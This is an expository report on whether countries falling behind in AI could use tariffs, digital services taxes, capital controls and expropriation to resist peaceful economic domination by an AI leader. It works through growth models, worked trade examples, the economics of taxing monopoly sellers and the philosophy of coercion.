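# Tariffs, capital controls and expropriation as defences against peaceful economic domination by an AI leader

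## What peaceful economic domination means and which defences exist

Peaceful economic domination means that one country comes to produce most of the world's output, or to own the assets that produce it, by growing, trading and investing, without attacking or threatening anyone. The United States, the largest economy today, produces about a quarter of world output. Some researchers now take seriously the prospect that artificial intelligence could give one country a far larger share. If AI systems come to do most of the work that people do, the country with the best systems might outgrow the others for years.

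Suppose that American firms build AI that can run laboratories, design machines and direct robots, and that firms in Germany, Brazil and India cannot. American output begins to double every few years. American companies sell software, medicines and machines to the rest of the world and use the profits to buy foreign factories and mines, all without force or threats from the US government. Could the German, Brazilian and Indian governments stop this by taxing imports, limiting what foreigners may own, or seizing what they already own? If they tried, would the US government begin to make threats? The country in front could equally be China. In this report, the *leader* is whichever country or bloc is furthest ahead in AI and growing faster than the rest, and a *laggard* is any country behind the leader that may try to limit the leader's economic weight.

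### How one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson made the economic case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), starting from ordinary growth. Economies have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size doesn't change, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large.

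Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any work a person can, would break this pattern if it came with capable robots. A country could then spend its output on new workers, in the form of chips and machines. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates the idea with an equation:

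Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If a leader starts at 1.5 and a laggard at 1, the leader reaches 6 by the time the laggard reaches 2, and 15 by the time the laggard reaches 2.5. The formula can hold only for a limited period, because it makes output infinite at a definite date. Davidson expects growth to stop eventually at the limits of technology, and followers could then catch up, unless the leader had used its head start to claim resources that nobody yet owns. Most of those resources are in space. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

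A footnote in the LessWrong forum copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expresses the same point in years. A country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both follow the same accelerating path, the gap stays at 14 years. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which gives the leader 128 times the laggard's output.

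So far the two countries have not traded with anyone. Real countries do, and they draw on their partners' growth as well as their own, so the contest is between trading blocs. If America had 25% of world output and stopped trading, the countries with the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can do without trading with the rest.

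A leader could reach a majority of world output by outgrowing other countries or by counting its allies' output with its own. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the present ratio of one to three would become eight to three, or a little over 70% of the total. The same gain would give China two thirds. The United States and its allies (the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already produce just over half. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and the allied majority is so thin (about 50.5% on Davidson's rounded figures) that Canada's departure would end it. Most of those allies would also be laggards with their own reasons to tax the leader.

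A leader with more than half of world output would still depend on other countries for some things. No country can make advanced semiconductors alone, and to do so the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson argues that this dependence would set the leader back but not stop it. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its majority and its faster growth. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to obtain terms that preserved its lead, though such a threat already stretches the meaning of "peaceful". When an economy doubles every year or faster, a short slowdown matters little compared with lasting dominance.

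Davidson finds the strongest objection to be that laggards can copy technologies the leader had to discover from scratch. Japan and China did this when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on training techniques that American firms had developed, and OpenAI's mere announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to reproduce. Buyers can also take a robot apart to copy it, or train their own models on the outputs of an AI they rent.

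To stop all this, the leader's government would have to ban its own companies from making many profitable sales. This would make the country poorer in the short run in order to raise its share later, and Davidson doubts that the United States as now governed would do it. It is more likely that a US-led bloc would extend today's export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian states, or that a small group would seize power and set out to dominate.

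One reader on LessWrong thought that Davidson had conceded too much. The reader argued that espionage and reverse engineering happen at human speed, so if the leader's AI makes progress a hundred times faster than normal, a copy that takes a year to make is worthless by the time it is finished. Davidson answered that laggards would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. They ended close to agreement that what matters is how good the laggards' AI is while the leader pulls away. Davidson granted that, in a very fast take-off, a six-month gap could leave German firms with Chinese AI too slow to catch up. Laggards can also fail to catch up when they have had a long time to copy. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) reports that Britain's output per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times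 Mali's today, although the technology of the Industrial Revolution has been available to copy for two centuries.

### How much growth the argument needs

Davidson calls the essay speculative and its conclusions lightly held. Davidson argues that the leader "likely could" outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to block copying, and is unsure whether copying would keep the United States or its bloc below 90% of world output. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

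Survey evidence supports that last remark. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists and skilled forecasters about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. Even when the economists were told to assume rapid progress, with AI ahead of people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, their median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title, they pointed to slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. They also gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. The survey closed in February 2026, so the 14% may already be out of date, but the 3.5% is harder to dismiss because it already assumes rapid progress. The experts disagreed more about how capable AI would affect an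 economy than about how capable AI would become.

Economists who model the feedback directly get larger numbers. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the theory, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the condition for explosive growth: the gains that flow from one field of research to another, and from higher output into more research, must together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) have American growth reaching 15% a year by 2030 in their extreme scenario and barely changing in their modest one, but they attach no probabilities to either.

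The economic advantage from Davidson's 14-year lead depends on the growth rate. At 3.5% growth, a country 14 years ahead has about 1.6 times its rival's output, hardly more than the 1.5 times it began with. At 15% it has about seven times as much, and if output doubles every two years, 128 times. Peaceful domination by growth alone therefore requires a growth rate near the top of the published range. A more conventional model of the world economy supports this conclusion. In *The Global Transition*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) project that "transformative" AI would raise the American share of world output in 2100 from 14.4% to 25.3%, about its current share.

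RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines its title phrase as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until followers can no longer contest it. In the report's simulations, early leads either fade as technology spreads and rivals invest, or compound into extreme dominance. Self-improving AI can produce that dominance, but reinvested profits and data from wide use can be enough without it.

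### Output share and income share

All the figures so far measure production on a country's territory. *Output share* is a country's gross domestic product (GDP) divided by world GDP. *Income share* is the part of world income that its residents receive, wherever they earn it. The official statistic for income is gross national income, which OECD's *Gross national income* defines as GDP plus net receipts from abroad of wages, property income, and taxes less subsidies on production. Property income includes interest, dividends and at least part of the profits that a foreign subsidiary reinvests, so a leader that reinvests its earnings in factories abroad still receives income by this measure.

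In Ireland, where foreign multinationals produce a large part of GDP, GDP and national income can grow at very different rates. According to the Central Statistics Office (CSO)'s *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025 (ANA 2025)*, GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025, while a modified measure of national income, meant to remove the distortions of globalisation, grew by 4.7%. CSO statisticians noted in an earlier release that most of the additional output flowed out of the Irish economy.

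With an AI leader, the gap between output share and income share could be far larger. Suppose the world produces 100, of which the leader produces 40 and the laggards 60. If half of the laggards' output goes to the owners of capital, and the leader's residents own half of that capital, then 15 flows to the leader. The leader then has 40% of world output but 55% of world income, so it might come to dominate through ownership without ever producing half of the world's output. Davidson thinks something like this is plausible, and expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. For example, American AI would instruct German workers in German factories. The output would be German, and the German government could tax it, but the essay leaves open whether American companies would take most of the profit and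 eventually buy the factories.

### What counts as coercion

Whether defences would push a peaceful leader into coercion depends on what counts as coercion. Most philosophers start from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another if it credibly announces that it will make an action less attractive to the other, who then refrains from it partly for that reason. But ordinary bargaining also fits this description, since a shopkeeper announces that you get nothing unless you pay. Nozick therefore distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the result of refusing with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A robber makes a threat because a victim who refuses ends up worse off than the baseline, whereas a travel agent makes an offer because a customer who declines a holiday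 package is no worse off than before.

"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. In *Coercion*, Kiener calls these the statistical and moral baselines. Where they conflict, Nozick used whichever one the recipient would prefer. The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer favoured a moral test, which in practice usually means checking whether the proposal would violate the recipient's rights.

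Suppose that a laggard's banks and hospitals run on the leader's AI, the laggard taxes the revenue, and the leader's government announces that the service will stop unless the laggard repeals the tax. This is a threat on the statistical baseline, because the laggard expected the service to continue. But if states have no duty to sell to one another, it violates no right, and on Wertheimer's test it is hard bargaining. Philosophers have argued over very similar cases. Friedrich Hayek held that the owner of the only spring in an oasis coerces the settlers who must meet his terms or die of thirst. An essay in Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet, replies that an owner who did not poison the other wells is supplying a vital service and may refuse to sell it. David Zimmerman argued that even an offer can coerce when the person making it has blocked the other party's alternatives, as a leader would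 have done if it had kept a laggard from buying chips elsewhere.

Coercion here means using force against another state, or threatening that unless it complies, it will be worse off than if existing trade, investment and services continued. This baseline is statistical, so analysts can check it against past dealings without first agreeing on what states owe one another. Its weakness, as in the slave case, is that it treats an unfair status quo as normal. Under this test, a leader that has always withheld its best AI and now offers it in return for lower tariffs counts as making only an offer. A laggard government that threatens to seize a foreign company's data centres unless the company cuts its prices is also practising coercion, and a leader may well describe its own reprisal as a response.

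The leader's possible acts fall into three groups:

- **Ordinary trade and investment** covers selling, lending, buying companies and turning down new deals. None of it is coercion on the baseline above.
- **Economic reprisal** means tariffs, sanctions or the withdrawal of a service in answer to a laggard's defence. It is coercion when the leader makes relief conditional on a change of policy, though someone who holds a rights baseline may see only a seller walking away.
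- **Force** means invasion, blockade or sabotage, or the threat of them. It is coercion on any of these baselines, although nuclear deterrence may limit its use.

Export controls can fall into either of the first two groups. A control is a reprisal if the leader imposes it in response to a laggard's tax. If the leader adopts it only to protect its lead and demands nothing, it is not a threat, even though it leaves the buyers worse off.

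### The defences

A laggard's defences differ mainly in whether they target what the leader sells, what it may buy, or what it already owns. A *tariff* is a tax on imports, which makes the leader's goods more expensive for domestic buyers, and an import ban shuts them out altogether. A *digital services tax* applies to the revenue that large, mostly foreign technology firms earn from users in the country, so it covers sales that involve no physical imports. Under *investment screening*, officials review foreign purchases of domestic firms or assets case by case, and can block them or attach conditions. *Capital controls* are legal limits or taxes on money crossing the border in either direction to buy or sell assets. *Expropriation* means that a government takes privately owned assets, with or without compensation, and it is called nationalization when the state keeps them.

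## Working out which part of the leader's income a defence can reach

A tariff does nothing to a factory that a foreign company already owns, and seizing factories does nothing to software that arrives over the internet. Before choosing a defence, a laggard's government needs to know where the leader's income comes from. There are three sources:

- **Home production** is what the leader makes for its own residents, companies and government.
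- **Exports** are what the leader makes and sells abroad, including AI services.
- **Foreign profits** are what the leader's residents earn on companies, land and other assets that they own abroad.

The leader's output consists of production for its home market and exports, and its income also includes foreign profits. Tariffs, import bans and digital services taxes act on exports, while investment screening, capital controls and expropriation act on foreign profits. None of them directly reaches production for the home market. For example, Germany has nothing to tax, block or seize when a robot in Texas builds another robot for an American buyer.

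### A worked example

Suppose the world produces 100, of which the leader produces 60. The leader sells 8 of its 60 abroad as AI services and uses the other 52 at home. Its residents also collect 5 in profits from assets in other countries, so the leader has 60% of world output but 65% of world income.

If the other countries seize everything that the leader's residents own abroad, pay nothing for it, and run it as well as the old owners did, they keep the 5 of income it earns, and the leader's income share falls to 60%. The leader's output share doesn't change, because the seized assets were never on its territory. The other countries can't take more, because the remaining 60 is earned inside the leader's borders.

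Suppose the other countries ban the leader's AI services instead. If the leader can find no other use for the chips and staff, it loses the 8 that it used to sell. The countries imposing the ban lose too, because their banks, hospitals and factories worked better with the AI. If they also lose 8, the leader's output falls to 52, but its share of the world total, which is now 84, rises to 62%.

| Defence | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's output share | Leader's income share |
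|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% | 65% |
| Full expropriation | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Import ban that costs the others 8 | 52 | 32 | 62% | 68% |
| Import ban that costs the others 4 | 52 | 36 | 59% | 65% |
| Expropriation plus a ban that costs the others 8 | 52 | 32 | 62% | 62% |

The two rows with only a ban assume that foreign profits stay at 5. Expropriation alone leaves the leader with 60% of world income, and adding the costly ban raises that share to 62%.

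### The proportional-loss rule

The ban that costs each side 8 backfires because 8 is 13.3% of the leader's output but 20% of everyone else's. To put this generally, let L be the leader's output and D the defenders' output, where the defenders are all the other countries together. A defence costs the leader a fraction a of its output and the defenders a fraction b of theirs. The ratio of the leader's output to the defenders' is then

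L(1 − a) / D(1 − b)

This is smaller than the original ratio, L/D, only if a is larger than b. So a defence lowers the leader's share of output only if it costs the leader a larger proportion of its output than it costs the defenders of theirs. In the example, the ban leaves the leader's share unchanged if it costs the others 13.3% of their output of 40, or 5.3.

The rule gets stricter as the leader grows. Against a leader with 25% of world output, the others reduce its share only if they lose less than 3 for every 1 it loses. That limit falls to 1 when the leader has 50% of world output, two thirds at 60% and a quarter at 80%. A trade barrier that costs both sides the same amount of money therefore reduces the leader's share if the leader has less than half of world output, but raises that share if the leader has more.

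Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, found that most pairs of countries today would lose roughly equal amounts of money if they stopped trading with each other. They calculated the short-run losses from a table of who bought what from whom in 2022, covering 80 economies and 50 industries, and assumed that 30% of the displaced trade would find no new buyer or seller. In the median pair, the side that loses more loses about 1.3 times as many dollars as the other. But a similar dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy, and in 94% of pairs the larger economy loses the smaller share. If Canada and the United States stopped trading, Canada would lose 9.3% of its economic activity and the United States 1.0%. For Mexico the figures are 10.9% and 0.6%, for Germany 1.9% and 0.3%, and for China 1.4% and 0.6%.

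A country that breaks with the leader alone therefore falls further behind it. The leader's share of the world economy can still fall, because that depends on how the leader's loss compares with the combined loss of all other countries. On Bhattathiripad and Veetil's figures, Canada's loss is only about 0.2% of economic activity outside the United States, while the United States loses 1.0% of its own. Ignoring any damage to third countries, the American share of the world economy would fall by a little over a tenth of a percentage point, and Canada would lose almost a tenth of its economy.

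The larger economy doesn't always lose less when trade breaks down. Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but a break between them would cost Korea 1.2% of its activity and Australia only 0.8%, because Korean factories need Australian fuel and ore. More generally, Bhattathiripad and Veetil found that a lost dollar of purchased inputs costs the buying country a median of 2.7 dollars of activity, while a lost dollar of sales costs the selling country 1.6. Losing purchases of finished consumer goods idles no factories. A ban on AI services could therefore hurt a laggard more than the leader, since much of what it banned would be an input to its own firms. If those medians applied to AI, a ban that cost the leader 8 would cost the others about 13.5, and the leader's output share would rise to 66%.

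But AI may be easier to give up than fuel, because people did the same work until recently. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a small country whose firms replace local workers with AI agents rented from abroad. The country's gain depends on how the firm and the foreign supplier split the saving. If wages have already fallen to the lowest that people will accept, the displaced workers end up idle. Then, if the supplier keeps more than about 15% of the saving, each further use of agents in local services such as accounting reduces the country's output, however cheap the agents are to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66%, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the agents.

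On this reasoning, a laggard could restrict foreign AI in local services with little or no loss of output, and might even gain, while a ban that included its exporters would be more likely to hurt. The thresholds are rough, because Levy Yeyati took the structure of the economy from Brazilian accounts but had no data on what AI suppliers charge or how much work their agents replace. The result doesn't cover a country where displaced workers find other jobs. Consumers may lose cheaper services even where output doesn't fall. A ban also does more harm the later it comes, because local skills fade. An accounting firm that has used foreign agents for ten years may have nobody left who can do the work, and the supplier can charge more when the contract is renewed.

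### Adding growth

The example so far leaves out growth. If the leader is growing faster than everyone else, a defence that lowers its share of world output this year may only postpone the year in which that share passes half.

Take a leader that starts with 25% of world output and grows 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows 10%. The rest of the world is three times as large at the start, so the leader passes half once it has made up a factor of three:

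t = ln 3 / ln(1.30 / 1.10) ≈ 6.6 years

If a defence cuts the leader's growth to 28% and leaves the others' growth at 10%, the leader passes half after 7.2 years, about eight months later than with no defence. If the same defence also cuts the others' growth to 8%, the leader passes half after 6.5 years, slightly sooner than with no defence. To delay the date until year 20, the defenders would have to hold the leader's growth down to about 16% without slowing their own.

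Taking away 13% of the leader's output once would gain the defenders only about ten months, even if they lost nothing themselves, because the leader would then go on growing at 30%.

How much an import ban slows the leader depends on what the leader does with its export earnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, the LessWrong reader who thought Davidson had conceded too much about copying, describes a leader that sells medicines, films and software to the rest of the world and spends the money on minerals and labour. It uses these to build robot factories that can build more robot factories, and once it has enough of them it no longer needs customers. In that case, exports matter far more at the beginning than their share of output suggests. When Kokotajlo argues that even a small country could outgrow the world, he accordingly makes an exception for a very strong embargo, though he doubts that it would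 necessarily work. Whether it did would depend on how much industry and raw material the leader needed to get started.

### Whether taxes would keep income abroad

In the worked example, foreign profits are only 5, but they could be much larger if Davidson is right that most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the leader's territory. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much this would benefit the countries hosting the factories.

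Kokotajlo compared the situation to colonialism. Europeans built factories, mines and railways in Africa, the Americas and India, often through peaceful trade, and Europe became dominant even though these assets were abroad. Davidson found the comparison chilling but replied that an American-owned factory in Germany still adds to German GDP, which the German government can tax. If more than half of world output is physical goods, and more than half of those are made outside the United States, other governments could tax more than a quarter of world output.

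Kokotajlo agreed that these governments would collect a substantial part of the profits if the leader let them. Their citizens would also earn money from labour and raw materials. He and Davidson still disagreed about what the money could buy. Davidson thought that a rich laggard could buy advanced AI and machinery and use them to compete, even for resources in space. Kokotajlo expected the leading AI company to keep its best systems for itself, sell its second-best, and refuse any sale that would help a customer become a rival.

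Much of this depends on how many companies sell advanced AI. A single seller could charge German factories nearly everything its AI was worth to them, and could choose its customers. If several compete, Davidson argues, the German firms might keep most of the gains, and a laggard that one seller refused could buy from another. A reply to Davidson's essay objected that there would be only a few such companies, and that superintelligent systems would be good at coordinating to keep prices high.

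The German tax also has a practical difficulty, because the money may leave Germany before it counts as profit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain that relies on foreign robots and foreign AI. Robots have to be where the work is, so a 15% tax on the income they generate raises 1.5% of the country's output. But the AI's owner charges local companies a licence fee, which they deduct before paying corporate tax. The fee comes to about 13% of the country's output every year, and corporate tax reaches almost none of it. Only a levy on AI revenue or a tax on the fee as it crosses the border can reach this income.

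If the fee is untaxed, the foreign owner in the simulation also spends it on shares in the host country's companies, until it holds about 70% of the country's capital. A 30% tax on the fee, with the proceeds paid out to residents, lowers this to about 40%. The 70% figure is close to a worst case for a fee of that size, because in Wossnig's basic model the foreign owner can spend the money only on local assets. Wossnig assumes the size of the fee and considers the assumption cautious, since a dominant supplier could raise its prices.

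The licence fee also weakens Davidson's point about German GDP. GDP, like Levy Yeyati's accounting, leaves out what a country's firms pay for foreign services. If a German factory makes goods worth 100 and pays 30 to an American company for the AI that runs it, the 30 is an American export and counts towards American GDP. Seizing the factory would give the German government the factory's profits and machines, but not the AI. The government could refuse to pay the fee, but the factory might then stop working.

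### Whether ASML could hold out

Laggards have one way to affect the leader's home production, which is to withhold something it needs. The usual example is the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. Davidson thought that if the leading AI company helped ASML design a much better machine, ASML might be able to insist on a large share of the profit. It has no real competitor, and if the offer was poor, it could wait six months and work with the AI company in second place.

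Kokotajlo thought the leading company would find a way round. It could hack ASML and steal its designs, try to buy ASML, bribe ASML's staff, or pay ASML's suppliers to work for it instead and build its own machines in less than six months. ASML is also close to the best case for the laggards. Companies that make robots or sell raw materials have more competitors, so the leading company could play them off against each other.

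Davidson replied that ASML keeps its secrets on computers with no internet connection and in its engineers' heads. Its factories contain many years of its suppliers' output, so even a much more efficient newcomer would need many months to replace them. But Davidson accepted that ASML's position would collapse if the leader could use sabotage or other means to stop everyone else from building comparable AI for years, because ASML would then have no second customer to wait for.

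Some of Kokotajlo's methods fall outside peaceful domination. Sabotage is force as defined above, and hacking and bribery are crimes. The Dutch government could use investment screening to block a purchase of ASML. A leader that kept to lawful trade could then only hire away the suppliers, which is slow. ASML's bargaining position therefore looks fairly strong as long as a second AI company is only months behind. If that company is years behind, ASML's position is weak even against a peaceful leader.

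### The end of catch-up growth

A defence that buys time is worth more if the laggards can use the time to catch up, as many could in recent decades. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US Council of Economic Advisers, describes the last 25 years as a great convergence, in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. The council asks whether AI will bring a second divergence like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution. The document promotes American dominance in AI and largely leaves AGI aside, but its figures should worry Europe. The EU's share of world GDP fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, and from 2013 to 2024 private investment in AI came to more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the EU.

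Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain why the convergence might stop. Developing countries have grown by selling their abundant labour and natural resources. AI can reduce the need for both, which would lower the prices of these countries' exports relative to their imports and could leave them poorer in absolute terms as well as further behind. A national government can tax the winners from a new technology and compensate the losers, but only within its own borders. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that China may have developed far enough to be among the winners.

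*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, extends the same reasoning to full automation. A poor country has many workers with little equipment, so a new machine adds more output there than in a rich country where the workers already have one. This is why importing machines and know-how has let poor countries grow quickly. Once machines no longer need workers, the advantage disappears, and a robot factory in Mali adds no more than the same factory in Ohio. Countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to their starting capital per person.

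Trammell makes a partial exception for countries with the right natural resources. For example, American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners already own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The argument depends on full automation. As long as some important work still needs people, countries with spare labour can keep catching up. Laggards might also copy the leader's technology, as Davidson expects, but copying a robot design doesn't give them as many robots as the leader has. If capital is the deciding factor, the foreign profits in the worked example matter more than one would expect from their 5% share of world income, because whoever receives them can reinvest them every year.

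Full automation would also make those profits harder to hold on to. Davidson expects factories to stay in Germany because the workers and existing machines are there. Trammell points out that a factory without workers can go almost anywhere, so owners can avoid a German tax by building their next one in another country. If an investor with equal capital in two countries puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the capital after about a decade at returns of 5% a year, or in less than a year at returns of 100%. The German government might therefore have a lot to tax when automation begins and much less a few years later, unless the other countries that could host the factories taxed them too.

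## Taxing the leader's exports: tariffs, digital levies and import bans

An American company can't sell AI in Germany without accepting the German government's terms, even if it can move a factory out of reach of a German tax. The government can set those terms through tariffs, levies on digital revenue and import bans. These measures can help a country behind in AI by taking part of the seller's gain as public revenue, or by protecting domestic companies that might one day compete. The two aims conflict, because a tax raises money only while imports continue, but domestic companies are most protected when imports stop.

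### Taking part of the seller's gain

In standard trade theory, a tariff can make a country richer if the country buys enough to affect the world price. Say a country imports 100 machines at 10 each, and every extra 1% it buys raises the price by a quarter of 1%. One more machine then costs the country 12.5: 10 for the machine, and 2.5 because the other 100 have all become slightly dearer. Each buyer sees only the price of 10, so together they buy too many. A 25% tariff makes them face the full cost. The general rule for the best tariff is

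t = 1 / ε

Here t is the tariff rate and ε is the elasticity of foreign export supply, the percentage by which foreign sellers expand their sales when the price they receive rises by 1%. In the example ε is 4. A small country can't move the world price, so its ε is infinite and its best tariff is zero. Even large countries are close to this case when they import AI services, because a supplier with enough chips can serve one more customer at about the same cost as the last.

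The rule assumes that sellers compete. A company that is the only supplier of advanced AI sets its own price, and a government can take some of its profit even if the country is small. Suppose demand in a laggard country is p = 10 − q, where p is the price of a subscription and q is the number sold, and the seller has no running costs. The seller makes its largest profit, 25, by charging 5 and selling 5 subscriptions. Buyers would have paid more than 5 for most of those subscriptions, so they gain 12.5, the area between the demand curve and the price.

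Now let the government charge a levy of t on each subscription. The seller's best response is to sell (10 − t)/2. The country's total gain, W, is the buyers' gain plus the tax revenue:

W = (10 − t)²/8 + t(10 − t)/2

This is largest when t is 3.33. The price rises to 6.67, so the buyers and the seller each bear half the levy. The seller's profit falls by 13.9, from 25 to 11.1, while the country's gain rises by only 4.2, from 12.5 to 16.7. The remaining 9.7 is lost because some firms that would have bought at 5 no longer buy.

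| Situation | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Tax revenue | Country's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, no tax | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| One seller, levy of 3.33 a unit | 6.67 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| One seller, 56% tax on revenue | 5 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| Import ban | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two sellers, no tax | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 | 22.2 |
| Many sellers, no tax | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
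| Many sellers, levy of 3.33 a unit | 3.33 | 0 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

A tax on revenue benefits the country more than a levy on each unit. A seller with no running costs still wants the largest possible revenue even if it keeps only 44% of it, so it leaves the price at 5. A 56% revenue tax therefore cuts its profit to the same 11.1 but raises the country's gain to 26.4. Real AI services have running costs, such as chips and electricity, so the seller passes on part of the tax. If each subscription cost 2 to run, a 50% revenue tax would raise the price from 6 to 7.

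Either tax passes the proportional-loss rule however large the leader is, because the seller loses and the buying country gains. A ban is less reliable because both sides lose, the seller 25 and the buyers 12.5. If the buyers are firms whose gain shows up in their output, losses in that ratio lower the leader's share only while the leader has less than two thirds of world output.

These gains depend on the seller staying. An AI company might leave a small market, even a profitable one, to discourage larger countries from copying the tax. The laggard would then lose the 12.5 it had before the tax. The levy of 3.33 would gain it only 4.2, so the levy is worth imposing only if the chance of withdrawal is below 25%. For the revenue tax, the threshold is about 53%.

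### What competition among AI sellers changes

Competition removes the profit that these taxes are meant to capture. If a second company offers an equally good service, and each decides how much to sell while taking the other's sales as given, the price falls to 3.33 and buyers gain 22.2 without any tax, which is more than the best levy could extract from a single seller. With many sellers, the price falls to the running cost, here zero, and buyers get the whole gain of 50. The country's own buyers would then pay all of a 3.33 levy, and the country would lose 5.6 overall.

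Today's AI market already has much of this competition, a lot of it from Chinese *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less for their high-end products than foreign competitors do. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. But they show that many buyers who can easily compare models choose the cheap ones.

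The leader can still charge extra for whatever its rivals can't yet do. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A hospital content with a model seven months behind the frontier has no reason to pay much more for the newest, so American sellers would earn little excess profit there for a revenue tax to collect. If the leader pulled far ahead, as peaceful domination requires, rival models would be poor substitutes, and both the excess profit and the revenue from taxing it would grow. But the laggard would then also have more to lose if the seller withdrew.

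### What it costs to close the market

A government that wants shelter more than revenue might keep foreign goods out altogether. Trade economists have a simple formula for what a country loses by doing this:

Loss = 1 − λ^(1/θ)

The loss is a fraction of real income, or what residents' income can buy. λ is the share of spending that goes to domestic goods before the country closes to trade. θ is the trade elasticity, the percentage by which spending on imports falls, relative to spending on domestic goods, when imports become 1% more expensive. A high θ means that buyers can easily replace imports with domestic goods.

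| Share of spending on home goods (λ) | Loss if θ = 5 | Loss if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 29% |

A country that spends 90% of its money at home and can easily replace its imports loses about 2% of its income, while one that spends half its money abroad, on things it can hardly make itself, loses 29%. Advanced AI could move a laggard from the first position towards the second. As firms replace their staff with rented foreign systems, the share of money spent at home (λ) falls, and if no domestic company can make anything similar, the ease of replacing imports (θ) falls too.

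Open-weight models push θ back up. When the price of a rented American system rises, a German bank can run a downloaded model on a German server instead. Most of the bank's spending then goes to German engineers, electricity suppliers and data-centre owners, so λ rises as well, although the chips still come from abroad. The other half of the table gives a rough idea of the possible benefit: for a country with a λ of 0.5, raising θ from 2 to 5 cuts the cost of closing by more than half.

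The benefit lasts only while the free models stay close to the best ones. A downloaded copy keeps working after its developer stops publishing, but it falls behind as the leader's systems improve. Some Chinese developers are already tightening their terms. In a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It also noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A laggard that relied on Chinese weights to shut out American AI would still depend on a foreign supplier.

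The formula describes a country that gives up all imports, so a ban on one leader's AI alone would cost less, especially if another country sold something similar. But the formula also understates some losses. Its simplest version leaves out the damage to firms that use imports as inputs, and it compares incomes at one moment, so it misses any growth that a country loses by using worse AI for ten years.

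### Whether shelter produces competitors

The usual reason for accepting such costs is the infant-industry argument. A new industry improves with practice, but it can't get that practice if an experienced foreign rival takes all the customers. Protection lets it learn, and the government can remove the protection once the industry is strong enough. The argument succeeds only if the industry does become competitive and the later gain exceeds what buyers lose in the meantime.

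The best evidence for protection comes from the Napoleonic Wars. Britain led the world in mechanized cotton spinning when Napoleon tried to close the European continent to British goods. Smugglers still brought in British yarn, but they had to take longer routes, many through southern Europe, so yarn became much harder to get in the north of the French Empire than in the south. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses this difference as a natural experiment. Regions gained protection because of the course of the war, not because their spinners were promising or had friends in government, so comparing them with less protected regions isolates the effect of protection.

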